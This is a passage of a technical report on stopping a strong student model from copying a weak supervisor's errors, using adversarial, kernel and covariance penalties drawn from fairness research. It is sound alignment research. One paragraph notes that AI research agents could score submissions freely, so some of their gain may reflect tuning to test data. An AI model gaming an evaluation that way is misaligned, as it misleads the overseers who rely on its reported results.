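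How much a conditional adversary penalizes such a student depends on how the two judges' errors overlap. The table assumes balanced classes, a supervisor that is right 80% of the time, and two other judges that are each right 95% of the time.

| Student | Accuracy | Agreement with W | Error gap | Conditional dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect student | 100% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Constant answer | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
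| Imitator with 10% of answers reversed | 74% | 90% | 80 points | 0.36 bits |
| Imitates a judge with unrelated errors | 95% | 77% | 0 | 0 |
| Imitates a judge who makes only some of the supervisor's errors | 95% | 85% | 25 points | 0.12 bits |

A more careful version of the same supervisor will probably resemble the last row, because its remaining mistakes are ones the supervisor also makes. The student in that row agrees with the weak labels more often than the perfect student does, but the adversary penalizes it. With the unrelated judge, the adversary finds no dependence to penalize, and only the weak labels favor the truth, by 3 points of agreement. If an unrelated judge is right 99% of the time, that advantage shrinks to 0.6 points, which may be too small to decide the outcome if the judge's answers are much easier for the student to learn than the truth.

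The method does even less to prevent a student from imitating the people who supply the gold labels. A student that reproduces their mistakes agrees with every gold label, so it appears perfect on the gold set.

### What a low penalty shows

A low conditional dependence is evidence against widespread copying of this particular supervisor on inputs like those in the gold set. To interpret the value, we should compare it with H(W|Y), the value for a pure imitator. For example, 0.04 bits would be half of H(W|Y) if the supervisor is right 99% of the time, but about 6% if it is right 80% of the time.

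A student can have a low penalty and still be inaccurate. The penalty is therefore best read together with accuracy on the gold set, which is a direct measure. If both fall, this suggests that the student is adding errors.

A student can have good accuracy and zero conditional dependence on the supervisor, yet still copy its labels on a single topic. The previous section's independent student erred on 20 of the inputs the supervisor got wrong (200 in total) and on 80 of the 800 it got right. Another student could copy all the supervisor's labels on a topic of 40 inputs, where half of those labels are wrong, and make its other 80 errors on other topics, all on inputs the supervisor got right. It would have the same accuracy, agreement with the supervisor and conditional dependence as the independent student. Finding the copying would require comparing errors topic by topic, with enough gold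 labels in each topic.

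## How the adversary is built and trained

Counting errors on the gold set shows how much a finished student depends on its supervisor, but the count does not work as a training penalty. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes their weights in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces a loss fastest. A small change in the weights usually leaves every yes-or-no answer the same, so an error count gives no direction to move in. A conditional adversary avoids this problem. It is a small trainable model that receives the student's output as a probability, and its loss changes smoothly with that probability.

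### The original algorithm

Zhang and colleagues train two models together. The predictor, with weights θ, estimates the probability Ŷ of an outcome Y, such as a person earning more than $50,000. The adversary, with weights φ, receives Ŷ and Y and predicts the protected attribute Z, such as sex. Each model has a cross-entropy loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the right answer. L_P is the predictor's loss on Y, and L_A is the adversary's loss on Z.

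In each training step, the adversary changes φ to reduce L_A, and the predictor moves θ in the direction opposite to

g − proj_h(g) − αh

where g is the gradient of L_P with respect to θ (the direction in which L_P rises fastest), h is the gradient of L_A with respect to θ, proj_h(g) is the component of g that lies along h, and α is the penalty weight. Moving against g makes the predictor more accurate. The term −αh raises the adversary's loss. The projection removes the part of the accuracy step that would change the adversary's loss.

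An example with two weights shows why the projection is used. Let g = (4, 3), h = (1, 0) and α = 1. Without the projection, the predictor moves against g − h = (3, 3). For a small step, this lowers the adversary's loss by 3 times the step size, which helps the adversary. Only an α above 4 would prevent this, and the necessary value changes from step to step. Also subtracting g's component along h, (4, 0), gives (−1, 3). A small step against this direction raises the adversary's loss by 1 times the step size and still lowers the predictor's loss by 5 times the step size.

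A simpler and more common version omits the projection. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) puts a gradient-reversal layer between the main model and the adversary. The layer passes values forward unchanged but multiplies gradients by −λ on the way back, so the main model minimizes L_P − λL_A. This has the same form as the objective analyzed earlier, I(S;W) − λ I(S;W|Y). The update with the projection is not in general the gradient of any single objective, and even at α = 0 the projection restricts what the predictor can learn. The thresholds for λ in the previous sections therefore apply only to the simpler version.

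### What the guarantee covers

The proof that this procedure leads to equalized odds has two parts. The easier part is the entropy comparison from the second section. A sufficiently flexible adversary can reach a loss of H(Z|Ŷ,Y), which equals H(Z|Y) only if Ŷ and Z are independent given Y.

In the other part, Zhang and colleagues show that training ends at such a point. The final adversary does at least as well as one that ignores Ŷ, since otherwise training would move it toward ignoring Ŷ. The final predictor leaves the adversary with at least as high a loss as a constant output would, since otherwise training would move the predictor toward a constant output. No adversary can gain anything from a constant output, so the final adversary does exactly as well as one that ignores Ŷ.

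Both claims about where training would move assume that L_A is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks mostly violate this assumption. Their proof also assumes that training converges. The guarantee also depends on which relationships the adversary can represent. If it can represent only linear ones, for example, the proof rules out only a linear relationship between prediction and attribute once Y is fixed.

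### The census experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on the UCI Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. The task was to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute was sex. The predictor was a logistic regression, and the adversary was about as small:

s = σ((1 + |c|) σ⁻¹(ŷ))

ẑ = w · [s, sy, s(1 − y)] + b

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and σ⁻¹ is its inverse. The adversary learns c, b and the three numbers in w. A large c pushes s close to 0 or 1, which lets the adversary use the yes-or-no decision as well as the probability behind it. Without the 1 added to |c|, s would not depend on the prediction at c = 0, and the adversary could get stuck there.

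At first the method often produced the wrong kind of fairness. Training settled in local minima, and the models came out closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Raising the penalty weight gradually helped. Zhang and colleagues set α = √t at step t and shrank the predictor's step size in proportion to 1/t, so that the product of the two still went to zero. They report these error rates on the test set:

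| Error | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners predicted to be high (false positives) | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |
| High earners predicted to be low (false negatives) | 44.9% | 44.6% | 36.7% | 43.5% |

The remaining differences between the sexes were not statistically significant, and overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. But much of the equality came from raising each error rate for the group that had the lower one. Women's false positive rate rose from 2.5% to 6.5%, and men's false negative rate rose by almost 7 points. Women made up a third of the test set but accounted for 191 of the 249 additional errors. Similarly, a student in weak-to-strong training can close its error gap by doing worse on easy inputs, as the previous section described.

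Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for weak-to-strong training. First, the dependence was small from the start: by the published counts, the yes-or-no predictions carried about 0.011 bits about sex given income, roughly 1% of the maximum of 0.88 bits. A student that imitates a supervisor with 80% accuracy has a conditional dependence of 0.72 bits, and the census result doesn't show that an adversary can remove that much. Second, the predictor learned from true incomes, whereas a student learns from W, the variable the adversary predicts, so the two parts of the student's objective conflict far more directly.

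The drift toward demographic parity would also do more damage. As the first section showed, a student whose output is independent of an 80%-accurate supervisor's label can be right at most 70% of the time. This failure is at least easy to notice, because with balanced classes such a student agrees with the weak labels only half the time, while a perfect student would agree 80% of the time.

### A version for weak labels

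The pseudocode below is a proposed adaptation of the gradient-reversal version. It uses the weak-labeled pool for the main loss and the gold set for the penalty.

```
Given:
  pool       inputs x with weak labels w
  gold set   inputs x with gold labels y and weak labels w
  S          pretrained student, weights θ
  B(y)       baseline: predicts w from y alone
  A(s, y)    adversary: predicts w from s and y, weights φ
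  λ          penalty weight

Fit B on the gold set. Set A equal to B.

Repeat:
  1. Update the adversary, k times:
       draw a gold batch (x, y, w)
       s = S(x), with θ fixed
       change φ to reduce loss(A(s, y), w)

  2. Compute the weak-label loss:
       draw a pool batch (x, w)
       L_weak = loss(S(x), w)

  3. Compute the penalty:
       draw a gold batch (x, y, w)
       D = loss(B(y), w) − loss(A(S(x), y), w)

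  4. Update the student, with φ fixed:
       change θ to reduce L_weak + λ · max(D, 0)
```

For a yes-or-no task, the baseline B is two numbers, the share of inputs in each true class that the supervisor labels 1. Its loss estimates H(W|Y), and the adversary's loss estimates H(W|S,Y), so D estimates the conditional dependence I(S;W|Y). If the student's output is a well-calibrated prediction of W, then L_weak equals H(W) − I(S;W). Minimizing L_weak + λD is then the same as maximizing I(S;W) − λ I(S;W|Y), as long as both losses use the same logarithm.

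Subtracting the baseline B makes the penalty zero when the adversary predicts no better than the baseline. It does not change the gradient while D is positive, because B does not depend on the student. An adversary loss of 0.60 bits indicates a dependence of 0.12 bits if the supervisor is right 80% of the time, but only 0.01 bits if it is right 85% of the time. A negative D means that the adversary predicts worse than the baseline, which is a sign that it is poorly trained, not that the student is unusually independent. The cutoff at zero prevents the student from lowering its total loss by making the adversary's predictions even worse.

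The census adversary's formula has no term in y alone, so when s is close to 0 it makes nearly the same prediction for both classes. An adversary for weak labels should instead start from B(y) and add a correction that depends on s, because it can only detect extra information in S if it already uses all the information in Y.

### What the adversary receives

The simplest input to the adversary is the student's logit, the logarithm of the odds that it assigns to the answer 1. For a yes-or-no task, the adversary could then have only four parameters, an intercept and a slope for each true class. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very simple adversary is enough when the label and the attribute are both discrete, however complex the predictor is.

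A single slope can detect only a steady trend, though. Suppose that Y = 1 and the student outputs 0.90 whenever the supervisor is right. When the supervisor is wrong, the student outputs 0.77 half the time and 0.96 the other half. The average logit is the same in both cases, so an adversary with a single slope misses this pattern, but one with a few hidden units would find it. All three outputs lead to the correct answer, so missing the pattern does no harm to someone who will use only the student's answers, and penalizing it could make the student's confidence less informative.

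Many fairness methods instead give the adversary the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. This imposes a much stricter requirement, as Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* If the hidden states are independent of an attribute within each true class, every output computed from them satisfies equalized odds, but the reverse does not hold. In their tests on chest X-rays, a separate classifier could use ordinary models' hidden states to distinguish women from men with the same diagnosis with an AUROC of 0.98 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Yet the models' equalized-odds gaps between the sexes were only 9 to 10 points.

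Hidden states would probably reveal the weak label even more readily, since the supervisor computes W from the same input that the student reads. A capable student might well represent that a question is likely to mislead the supervisor, and still answer it correctly. Parikh and colleagues describe a related problem. If patients in one group tend to be sicker than patients with the same diagnosis in another, making the hidden states independent of group means representing patients of different severity as if they were alike. For a student, the two groups are the inputs the supervisor labeled correctly and those it got wrong. The inputs it got wrong tend to be harder, so making the hidden states independent of group would remove information about difficulty that the student may need.

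The requirement is also hard to meet. Parikh and colleagues mainly used normalizing flows, which map each group's data to a common distribution, and applied them within each true class. Newly trained classifiers could still predict the attribute within a class, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.62 across seven tasks. Even so, the equalized-odds gap shrank on six of the tasks, to between 1 and 8 points. On the seventh, where one subgroup had fewer than 80 members, it grew from 20 to 28 points. So the logits are the better input for a task with a fixed set of answers. When the student's output is a long text, the adversary has to take the text or the hidden states as input, despite the risk of scrambling described in the previous section.

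### Adversaries that use the true class

An adversary that receives the true label may still use it poorly. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, compared several designs that all took the main model's last hidden layer as input. One also took the true class, as in Zhang's method. Another used a separate adversary for each class. Their own design passed the hidden layer through a component shared by all classes and a component specific to the true class, then added the results.

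They tried these on two tasks: predicting the sentiment of tweets without disadvantaging speakers of African American English, and predicting a person's profession from a biography without regard to gender or economic status. The table gives results for the fairest models that lost at most 5% accuracy on development data. The gap summarizes how much the rate of correct answers within a class differs between groups, and 0 is ideal. The ranges are standard deviations over five runs.

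| Adversary | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3 ± 0.5 | 38.8 | 81.5 ± 0.2 | 44.5 |
| Without the true class | 68.1 ± 10.1 | 7.1 | 77.2 ± 3.0 | 38.0 |
| Without the true class, larger | 72.5 ± 2.3 | 8.0 | 77.9 ± 2.9 | 37.9 |
| True class as an extra input | 67.9 ± 10.1 | 6.3 | 77.6 ± 1.1 | 40.1 |
| Separate adversary for each class | 68.3 ± 10.3 | 4.7 | 77.6 ± 3.3 | 34.5 |
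| Shared and class-specific parts | 70.3 ± 0.5 | 4.8 | 77.6 ± 2.4 | 36.3 |

Adding the class as an input made little difference, and on biographies the gap was slightly larger. Separate adversaries and the combined design both reduced the gap further. A larger adversary without access to the class did not, so the improvement came from the structure, not the number of parameters.

A likely reason is that a simple adversary with the class as an extra input can shift its prediction between classes, but must respond to the main model's output in the same way in each. This limitation may matter less for copied errors than for demographic attributes. If the student copies the supervisor's errors, W = 1 is more likely when S = 1 in both true classes, so a single slope would detect the copying. Class-specific slopes become necessary when the error gap is positive in one class and negative in the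 other, because the two gaps would partly cancel in a single slope. With only two classes, class-specific slopes add just one parameter, so there is little reason to leave them out.

The biography experiment is also the closest precedent for training on two streams of data. Only 28% of the biographies were annotated with both protected attributes, so Han and colleagues trained the main model on all of them and the adversary on the annotated part. This made the trade-off between accuracy and fairness somewhat worse. But the annotated part contained over 72,000 training examples, and the other biographies were missing protected attributes, not true labels. Han and colleagues also froze the pretrained language model and trained only a small network on top of it, whereas weak-to-strong experiments usually fine-tune the whole student.

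### Unstable training

Adversarial training can be unreliable. The standard deviations of 10 points in the table mean that a run with the same settings but a different random seed could produce a far less accurate model. Zhang and colleagues call the method "touchy" and report that wrong settings make it diverge quickly. *BLIND* (2022), a study of removing bias without demographic labels, reports that its authors tried adversarial training early on and gave it up as "highly unstable and impractical".

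Much of the difficulty in training comes from the penalty weight. Han and colleagues searched values from 0.001 to 1,000. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, a weight of 5 reduced one model to chance accuracy on its main task, and weights above 5 made training extremely unstable. In the previous section's example of shared difficulty, the useful range for λ was about 1.9 to 3.9. The fairness figures are not directly comparable with that range, because the losses and inputs differ, but they suggest that instability could begin close to the values a student would need.

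Increasing λ during training, as in the census experiment, seems well suited to weak labels. Large students often learn the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later, so an early penalty has little to remove and can disturb useful learning. But if the penalty starts too late, the student has to unlearn errors it has already copied.

The number of adversary updates per student update, k in the pseudocode, matters because an outdated adversary gives misleading gradients. Suppose the adversary has learned that a high output goes with W = 1. The student can then raise the adversary's loss by lowering its outputs where W = 1. If the adversary does not adapt, the student will keep lowering them past the point of independence, until low outputs go with W = 1. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary at intervals and giving it time to train before it affected the main model, but neither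 improved on their other methods. Their adversary was a neural network that read hidden states. An adversary with four parameters needs so little compute that it can train to convergence before every student update. A formula might then be able to replace it, as in the non-adversarial penalties of the next section.

Small gold sets make training harder. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time, about one in five random batches of 32 gold inputs contains none of its mistakes, and so gives no information about how the student behaves where the supervisor is wrong. Larger batches help. Giving rare cases more weight is another option, but when Han and colleagues reweighted their adversary's training data to balance the groups within each class, the trade-off between accuracy and fairness did not improve. Reweighting would also change H(W|Y), so B would need the same weights.

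The other difficulty is that training reuses the same gold inputs many times. With 500 gold inputs, a pool of 20,000 and batches of 32 from each, one pass through the pool takes 625 steps, and the penalty uses every gold input 40 times. The student may then learn to keep the penalty low only on those 500 inputs, which is a reason to keep separate gold data to test for this.

### What a trained adversary misses

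A low penalty at the end of training can mean that the student is independent of the supervisor, or only that the adversary failed to find the dependence. Elazar and Goldberg tested for the second possibility. They trained a model to classify tweets, with an adversary that predicted the author's race, gender or age from the model's hidden state. They balanced the data so that chance accuracy was 50% and the task label carried no information about the attribute. During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, as it would if the hidden state carried no information about the attribute.

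They then froze the model and trained a new classifier on its hidden states. In one case, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0%, while a new classifier with the same architecture and data reached 56.0%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, new classifiers reached 56% to 63%, compared with 59% to 72% without adversarial training. Adversarial training had therefore removed only part of the information, although the adversary's accuracy suggested it had removed all of it.

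Stronger adversaries helped inconsistently. Larger ones worked better for gender and age, but not for race on the sentiment task. Training against five adversaries at once lowered the new classifier's accuracy from 56.0% to 54.8%, but with ten the main model could not learn its task. *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training* (2021) also used several independently initialized adversaries, and added a constraint that makes them detect different information. In the later comparison by Han and colleagues, this version was 71.9% accurate on the tweets, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The standard deviation rose to 12.9 points when they allowed a larger loss of accuracy in exchange for fairness.

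Tests with new classifiers can also overestimate how much demographic information remains after adversarial training. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2019), which Elazar coauthored, repeated the gender and age experiments. The new classifiers still reached 53% to 54% on tweets from the same collection by authors absent from the training data, but mostly fell to around 50% on other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews. Classifiers trained on a model that had never had an adversary also mostly fell to around 50% on those other collections, which suggests that the classifiers had picked up patterns specific to one sample of text. The paper did not retest race, where the original study had found the most information before adversarial training.

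These results suggest checking a weakly supervised student after training by freezing it, training a new adversary on one part of the gold set, and measuring D on another part that neither model has used. The original adversary's value of D should not count as evidence on its own. A recovered dependence is also weaker evidence when the adversary's input has many dimensions, because accidental patterns are easier to find. The classifiers in both studies took hidden states with hundreds of dimensions as input. An adversary that takes only a logit and a true label is far less likely to find such patterns.

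### No direct trial so far

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published a trial of a conditional adversary in weak-to-strong training. Recent work on copied errors uses other methods. Li and Cai, for instance, choose and weight supervisors according to which of their errors a student will inherit, rather than penalizing the student.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), the broadest search for weak-to-strong methods so far, also did not turn up this method. Nine AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and tested methods for about 800 hours in total. The task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so part of that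 gain may reflect tuning to the test data. Still, the best method also beat the human baselines on mathematics and coding tasks not used in the search.

Wen and colleagues sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, such as self-training, data filtering and new loss functions, and described five methods in detail. None of the five is a conditional adversary. The closest, which had a PGR of 0.78, estimates how the supervisor's error rates vary with features such as its confidence, and uses these estimates to correct the weak labels before the student trains on them. It models how W depends on Y, as the baseline B does, but does not penalize the student.

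Wen and colleagues removed all gold labels from the agents' working environment. A conditional adversary needs those labels to condition on, so the agents' failure to propose one is only weak evidence against the method. The environment has been released, and one fine-tuning run in it takes less than two hours, so a first trial would mainly require restoring the gold labels for a few hundred training examples.

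## Measuring the dependence without an adversary

On a yes-or-no task, an adversary that receives only the student's output and the gold label has very little to learn, so a direct calculation can replace it. This removes the second model and the instability of training it.

### Comparing averages within each class

Take a batch from the gold set and sort it by true class and weak label. Within each class, compare the student's average output where W = 1 with its average where W = 0. The penalty is the sum of the two squared differences. Here is a batch of eight:

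| True class | Weak label | Student's outputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y = 1 | W = 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Y = 1 | W = 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Y = 0 | W = 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Y = 0 | W = 0 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 |

The penalty is (0.8 − 0.3)² + (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.41. If every output were 0 or 1, each difference would equal the error gap in its class. Unlike an error count, the averages change smoothly, so they can be used in a training penalty.

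In the class Y = 1, the penalty pushes the output of 0.3 up, toward the truth, and pushes the three outputs above it down, each a third as hard. Training on the weak labels resists both changes, but raising the low output contradicts only one weak label, while lowering the other three contradicts three. When the supervisor is usually right, training on its labels therefore favors raising the low output over lowering the others.

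Bechavod and Ligett (2017) tested almost the same penalty in *Penalizing Unfairness in Binary Classification*, using the score behind each prediction instead of the probability. In one task, they used 5,278 criminal records to predict who would reoffend within two years. Ordinary logistic regression was 67.2% accurate, but its false positive rates for black and white defendants differed by 20 points and its false negative rates by 30. The squared penalty reduced these differences to 2 and 3 points and the accuracy to 66.1%. On census data, it reduced the difference in false negative rates between the sexes from 39 points to 9, and accuracy fell from 80.0% to 78.3%. As in the census experiment with an adversary, the models learned from true outcomes, not from the attribute.

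Equal averages do not guarantee equal error rates. Suppose that Y = 1 and the student outputs 0.6 whenever the supervisor is right. When the supervisor is wrong, the student outputs 0.9 half the time and 0.3 the other half. Both averages are 0.6, so the penalty is zero, but with a cutoff of 0.5 the error rates differ by 50 percentage points, so we should still count errors after training.

### Covariance and kernel penalties

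A covariance penalty also works when the labels are numbers, such as a supervisor's confidence. Jiang and Veitch (2022), in *Invariant and Transportable Representations for Anti-Causal Domain Shifts*, used one to separate two parts of a model's output in classification tasks. It relies on the fact that if A and B are independent given D, then

E[A(B − E[B|D])] = 0.

For a student, A is the student's output S, B is the weak label W, and D is the true class Y. The term W − E[W|Y] is the part of the weak label that the true class does not predict. In the batch above, the supervisor gives the label 1 to three quarters of the inputs with Y = 1, so for those inputs the term is 0.25 where W = 1 and −0.75 where W = 0. Multiplying each input's term by the student's output and averaging over all eight inputs gives 0.084.

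Jiang and Veitch describe the condition as "necessary but not sufficient" for independence. For a yes-or-no task, the covariance is a weighted sum of two differences between averages, one within each class, so a difference of +50 points in one class can cancel −50 points in the other. Computing the covariance separately in each class prevents this cancellation but still compares only averages.

The covariance is more practical because we can calculate E[W|Y] once from the whole gold set. The direct gap is defined only if each class in the batch contains both weak labels. If the supervisor is right 95% of the time and the classes are balanced, about 70% of random batches of 32 have at least one class with no supervisor mistakes, so the gap for that class is undefined.

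The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures whether inputs with similar student outputs also tend to have similar weak labels. It scores similarity with a function called a kernel. Within one true class, HSIC compares the whole distribution of student outputs where W = 1 with the distribution where W = 0, not just their averages. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, it would detect the difference between a constant output of 0.6 and a mixture of 0.9 and 0.3.

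### CIRCE

Measuring HSIC within each class works only when the labels are discrete. For continuous labels, Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022) developed a measure called CIRCE in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*. Their model predicts a target Y from features φ(X), which should be independent of a distractor Z given Y. In this report's notation, φ(X) is the student's output S, Z is the weak label W, and Y is the gold label.

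Before the student trains, CIRCE uses separate data to fit, once, a regression that predicts features of W from Y. Then, for every pair of inputs in a batch, it multiplies three similarities: between the student's two outputs, between the two gold labels, and between the regression's residuals for the two weak labels. The penalty is the sum of these products divided by B(B − 1), where B is the batch size. With sufficiently rich kernels, the quantity that the penalty estimates is zero exactly when S and W are independent given Y.

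On a yes-or-no task, the regression reduces to two numbers, the share of each class that the supervisor labels 1. With the simplest kernels, CIRCE becomes the sum of the squared within-class covariances. This is a weighted form of the direct gap penalty, so CIRCE adds little unless we choose a richer kernel for S.

Pogodin and colleagues compared CIRCE with two other measures. The first, HSCIC, is a conditional version of HSIC that needs three regressions, two of them repeated in every batch. The second, the generalized covariance measure (GCM), comes from Shah and Peters (2018), *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. It regresses both S and W on Y and takes the covariance of the residuals, so it also needs a new regression whenever the student changes.

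The first tests used 10,000 synthetic examples per case. "Sensitivity" in the table is how much predictions vary when only the distractor changes.

| Penalty | Case 1: squared error | Case 1: sensitivity | Case 2: squared error | Case 2: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0002 | 0.180 | 0.027 | 0.258 |
| GCM | 0.198 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.169 | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| HSCIC | 0.197 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1.168 | 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
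| CIRCE | 0.197 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.168 | 7 × 10⁻¹¹ |

All three penalties removed almost all of the sensitivity, with practically the same increase in error. On harder problems, where Y had 20 dimensions, HSCIC failed completely, and GCM lost more accuracy than CIRCE for the same independence.

In an image test, the model had to find a shape's vertical position. The horizontal position was a good clue to it in the training images but was unrelated to it in the test images. CIRCE and GCM both did well when the relationship between the positions was linear. When it was nonlinear, CIRCE did best, HSCIC came second and GCM did poorly. On photographs of faces, where the task was to estimate the camera pose regardless of the lighting, CIRCE did slightly better than HSCIC.

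None of these comparisons included an adversary, and the models trained on the true target throughout. *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (He, Pogodin and colleagues, 2025) reports that CIRCE is useful as a training penalty but generally makes a much worse statistical test. CIRCE should therefore not replace a count of errors when we evaluate the finished student.

### Bias in small batches

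We could also estimate I(S;W|Y) by counting how often each combination of labels occurs and using those frequencies in the formula. This "plug-in" estimate is too high on average because chance patterns in a small sample make W look more predictable than it is. Mutual information cannot be negative, so when the true value is zero, any error is an overestimate and the errors do not average out.

*Ranking by Dependence* (2012) gives the size of the bias for two variables, to a first approximation, as the degrees of freedom divided by twice the sample size. For yes-or-no labels, each true class contributes one degree of freedom. If S and W are independent given Y, the estimate from n inputs therefore averages about

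2 / (2n) = 1/n nats.

In a batch of 32, the bias is about 0.03 nats, or 0.045 bits (a nat is about 1.44 bits). That is five times the dependence from shared difficulty in the earlier example, and more than half of the 0.08 bits of dependence for a student that fully imitates a supervisor with 99% accuracy.

Subtracting 1/n would not fully solve the problem, because the bias depends on the student. A perfect student and a student that always answers "no" both give answers that never vary within a class, so their estimates are exactly zero in every batch. The bias therefore rewards uniform answers within each class, whether or not they are correct.

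Squared gaps have the same problem. If a student is right 90% of the time and errs independently of a supervisor that is right 80% of the time, its measured gap in each class will typically be about 20 points in either direction in batches of 32. Squaring makes gaps in both directions count as a penalty. One remedy is to measure the gap in two independent batches and multiply the results. The chance errors in the two batches are unrelated, so the product averages to the true squared gap.

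Larger batches are simpler. *fairret* (2023), a framework for fairness penalties, reports that its penalty is "mostly meaningless" in very small batches, but closely matches the value for all 39,133 test examples once batches reach about 1,024. With 500 gold inputs, we could use the whole gold set at every step. If each step also uses 32 inputs from the weak-labeled pool, this processes about eight times as many inputs as a gold batch of 32 would. Using the whole gold set removes the variation between batches, but the estimate still has a bias of about 0.003 bits because the gold set is itself a sample.

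*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses a smooth version of the plug-in estimate as a training penalty and argues that the estimate tends to be too high, whereas a poorly trained adversary can miss dependence.

### Gold labels that do not form classes

All these calculations become harder as the number of answer options grows. With K options for each label, the bias is approximately K(K − 1)²/(2n) nats. For 500 gold inputs, this is 0.002 nats with two options, 0.036 with four and 0.81 with ten. With ten options, most combinations of labels are missing from the data, so the approximation is unreliable.

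The extreme case is a gold label that never repeats, such as an exact quantity or a written answer. Each value of Y then has only one example, so we can't compare inputs with W = 1 and W = 0 that share the same Y. Shah and Peters studied tests for conditional independence when the conditioning variable is continuous. They proved that if a test raises a false alarm at most 5% of the time for every conditionally independent distribution with a density, it also detects real dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random. This holds for any form of dependence and any sample size.

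He and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with two measurements that each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a third number, plus noise. The measurements are independent given that number, but they look dependent to anyone who does not know to check that digit. A test that allows for every such hidden explanation can never conclude that two variables are dependent given a third.

Relaxing the requirement helps only partly. In *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, Sutherland (2026) considered tests whose false alarm rate only has to fall to 5% eventually, at a speed that may differ between distributions. Some of these tests detect many kinds of dependence, but each test has some dependent distributions that it detects barely more than 5% of the time, even with unlimited data.

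The result does not apply to discrete labels. Shah and Peters note that if the conditioning variable has two values, we can run an ordinary independence test for each value and combine the results. Sutherland proved that when the conditioning variable is discrete, some tests keep false alarms below the chosen rate at every sample size and detect any dependence with enough data.

For continuous labels, practical methods assume that similar values of Y go with similar distributions of S and W. This may be reasonable for a temperature, but it is less so for text or images. Smoothness alone may not capture the relevant structure there, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Doubly Robust Conditional Independence Testing with Generative Neural Networks*. For kernel tests, He and colleagues trace false alarms mainly to errors in the regressions on the conditioning variable.

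An adversary has the same difficulty if, for example, the gold labels are model essays and it is poor at extracting the correct conclusion from them. A good student states that conclusion plainly, which helps the adversary predict the supervisor's label, so the student receives a penalty for being right. Turning the task into discrete judgments is safer. Burns and colleagues did this with their question-answering tasks by asking whether a proposed answer is correct.

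### Correcting the answers after training

Hardt and colleagues proposed a method that leaves training unchanged. It takes a trained model's yes-or-no answer and the protected attribute, and outputs 1 with a probability that depends on both. A linear program chooses the four probabilities, one for each combination of answer and attribute, to minimize errors subject to equalized odds. Here the attribute is W, and the gold set would supply the frequencies the program needs.

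The method needs W for every new input, including after deployment. This is feasible if the supervisor is a small model, but it defeats the purpose if the supervisor is a person whose time is scarce. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, proved that, under certain conditions, the method still reduces bias when the attribute is noisy in the data used to choose the probabilities. Their guarantee assumes the true attribute is available at prediction time, so it does not cover using a guess in place of the supervisor's label.

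Even with W available, correcting a student to satisfy equalized odds can severely reduce its accuracy. The partial copier from the second section is right on 90% of inputs, and all its errors repeat the supervisor's. The best correction reverses a third of the answers that match the supervisor's and keeps all its others, which lowers accuracy to 67%. A pure imitator can only be corrected to give constant or random answers, which are right 50% of the time.

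A training penalty can do better because it can change which information the student uses. Bechavod and Ligett show this with two clues to the true label, which are independent given that label. One is the protected attribute, which is right 90% of the time, and the other is right 80% of the time. An ordinary classifier simply copies the attribute, and correcting its answers afterward leaves 50% accuracy. With a strong enough penalty, training switches to the other clue and reaches 80%. (Correcting the model's probabilities instead of its final answers can preserve more information, and Hardt and colleagues also describe that version.)

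### When an adversary is worth the trouble

The broadest comparison of these approaches comes from fairness research, where Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets for *FFB*. For most methods, a larger penalty weight generally produced fairer predictions, but adversarial training gave scattered results, with no consistent trade-off between accuracy and fairness. HSIC had the best trade-off overall, though it did less well on images. The main comparisons measured demographic parity, so they are better evidence about stability than about how well each method would achieve equalized odds.

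A middle option for tasks with several discrete answers is to replace the neural adversary with a small matrix of numbers, as Lowy, Baharlouei and colleagues (2021) did in *A Stochastic Optimization Framework for Fair Risk Minimization*. For yes-or-no answers, their method estimates the squared correlation between S and W within each class. Its batch gradients are unbiased, and they proved that training converges to an approximate solution with any batch size, even 1. They found no such guarantee for earlier methods, including the original adversarial algorithm.

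An adversary makes more sense when the student's output is a long text or a large set of activations. Averages then discard too much information, and a kernel needs a similarity measure chosen in advance, whereas an adversary can learn which features reveal the weak label. An adversary may also help when the weak label is complex, such as a written critique. But in these cases it is also most likely to fit accidental patterns if there are only a few hundred gold examples. For a yes-or-no task, a first trial should use the direct gap penalty on large gold batches, or HSIC within each class if the student's confidence matters as well as its answers.

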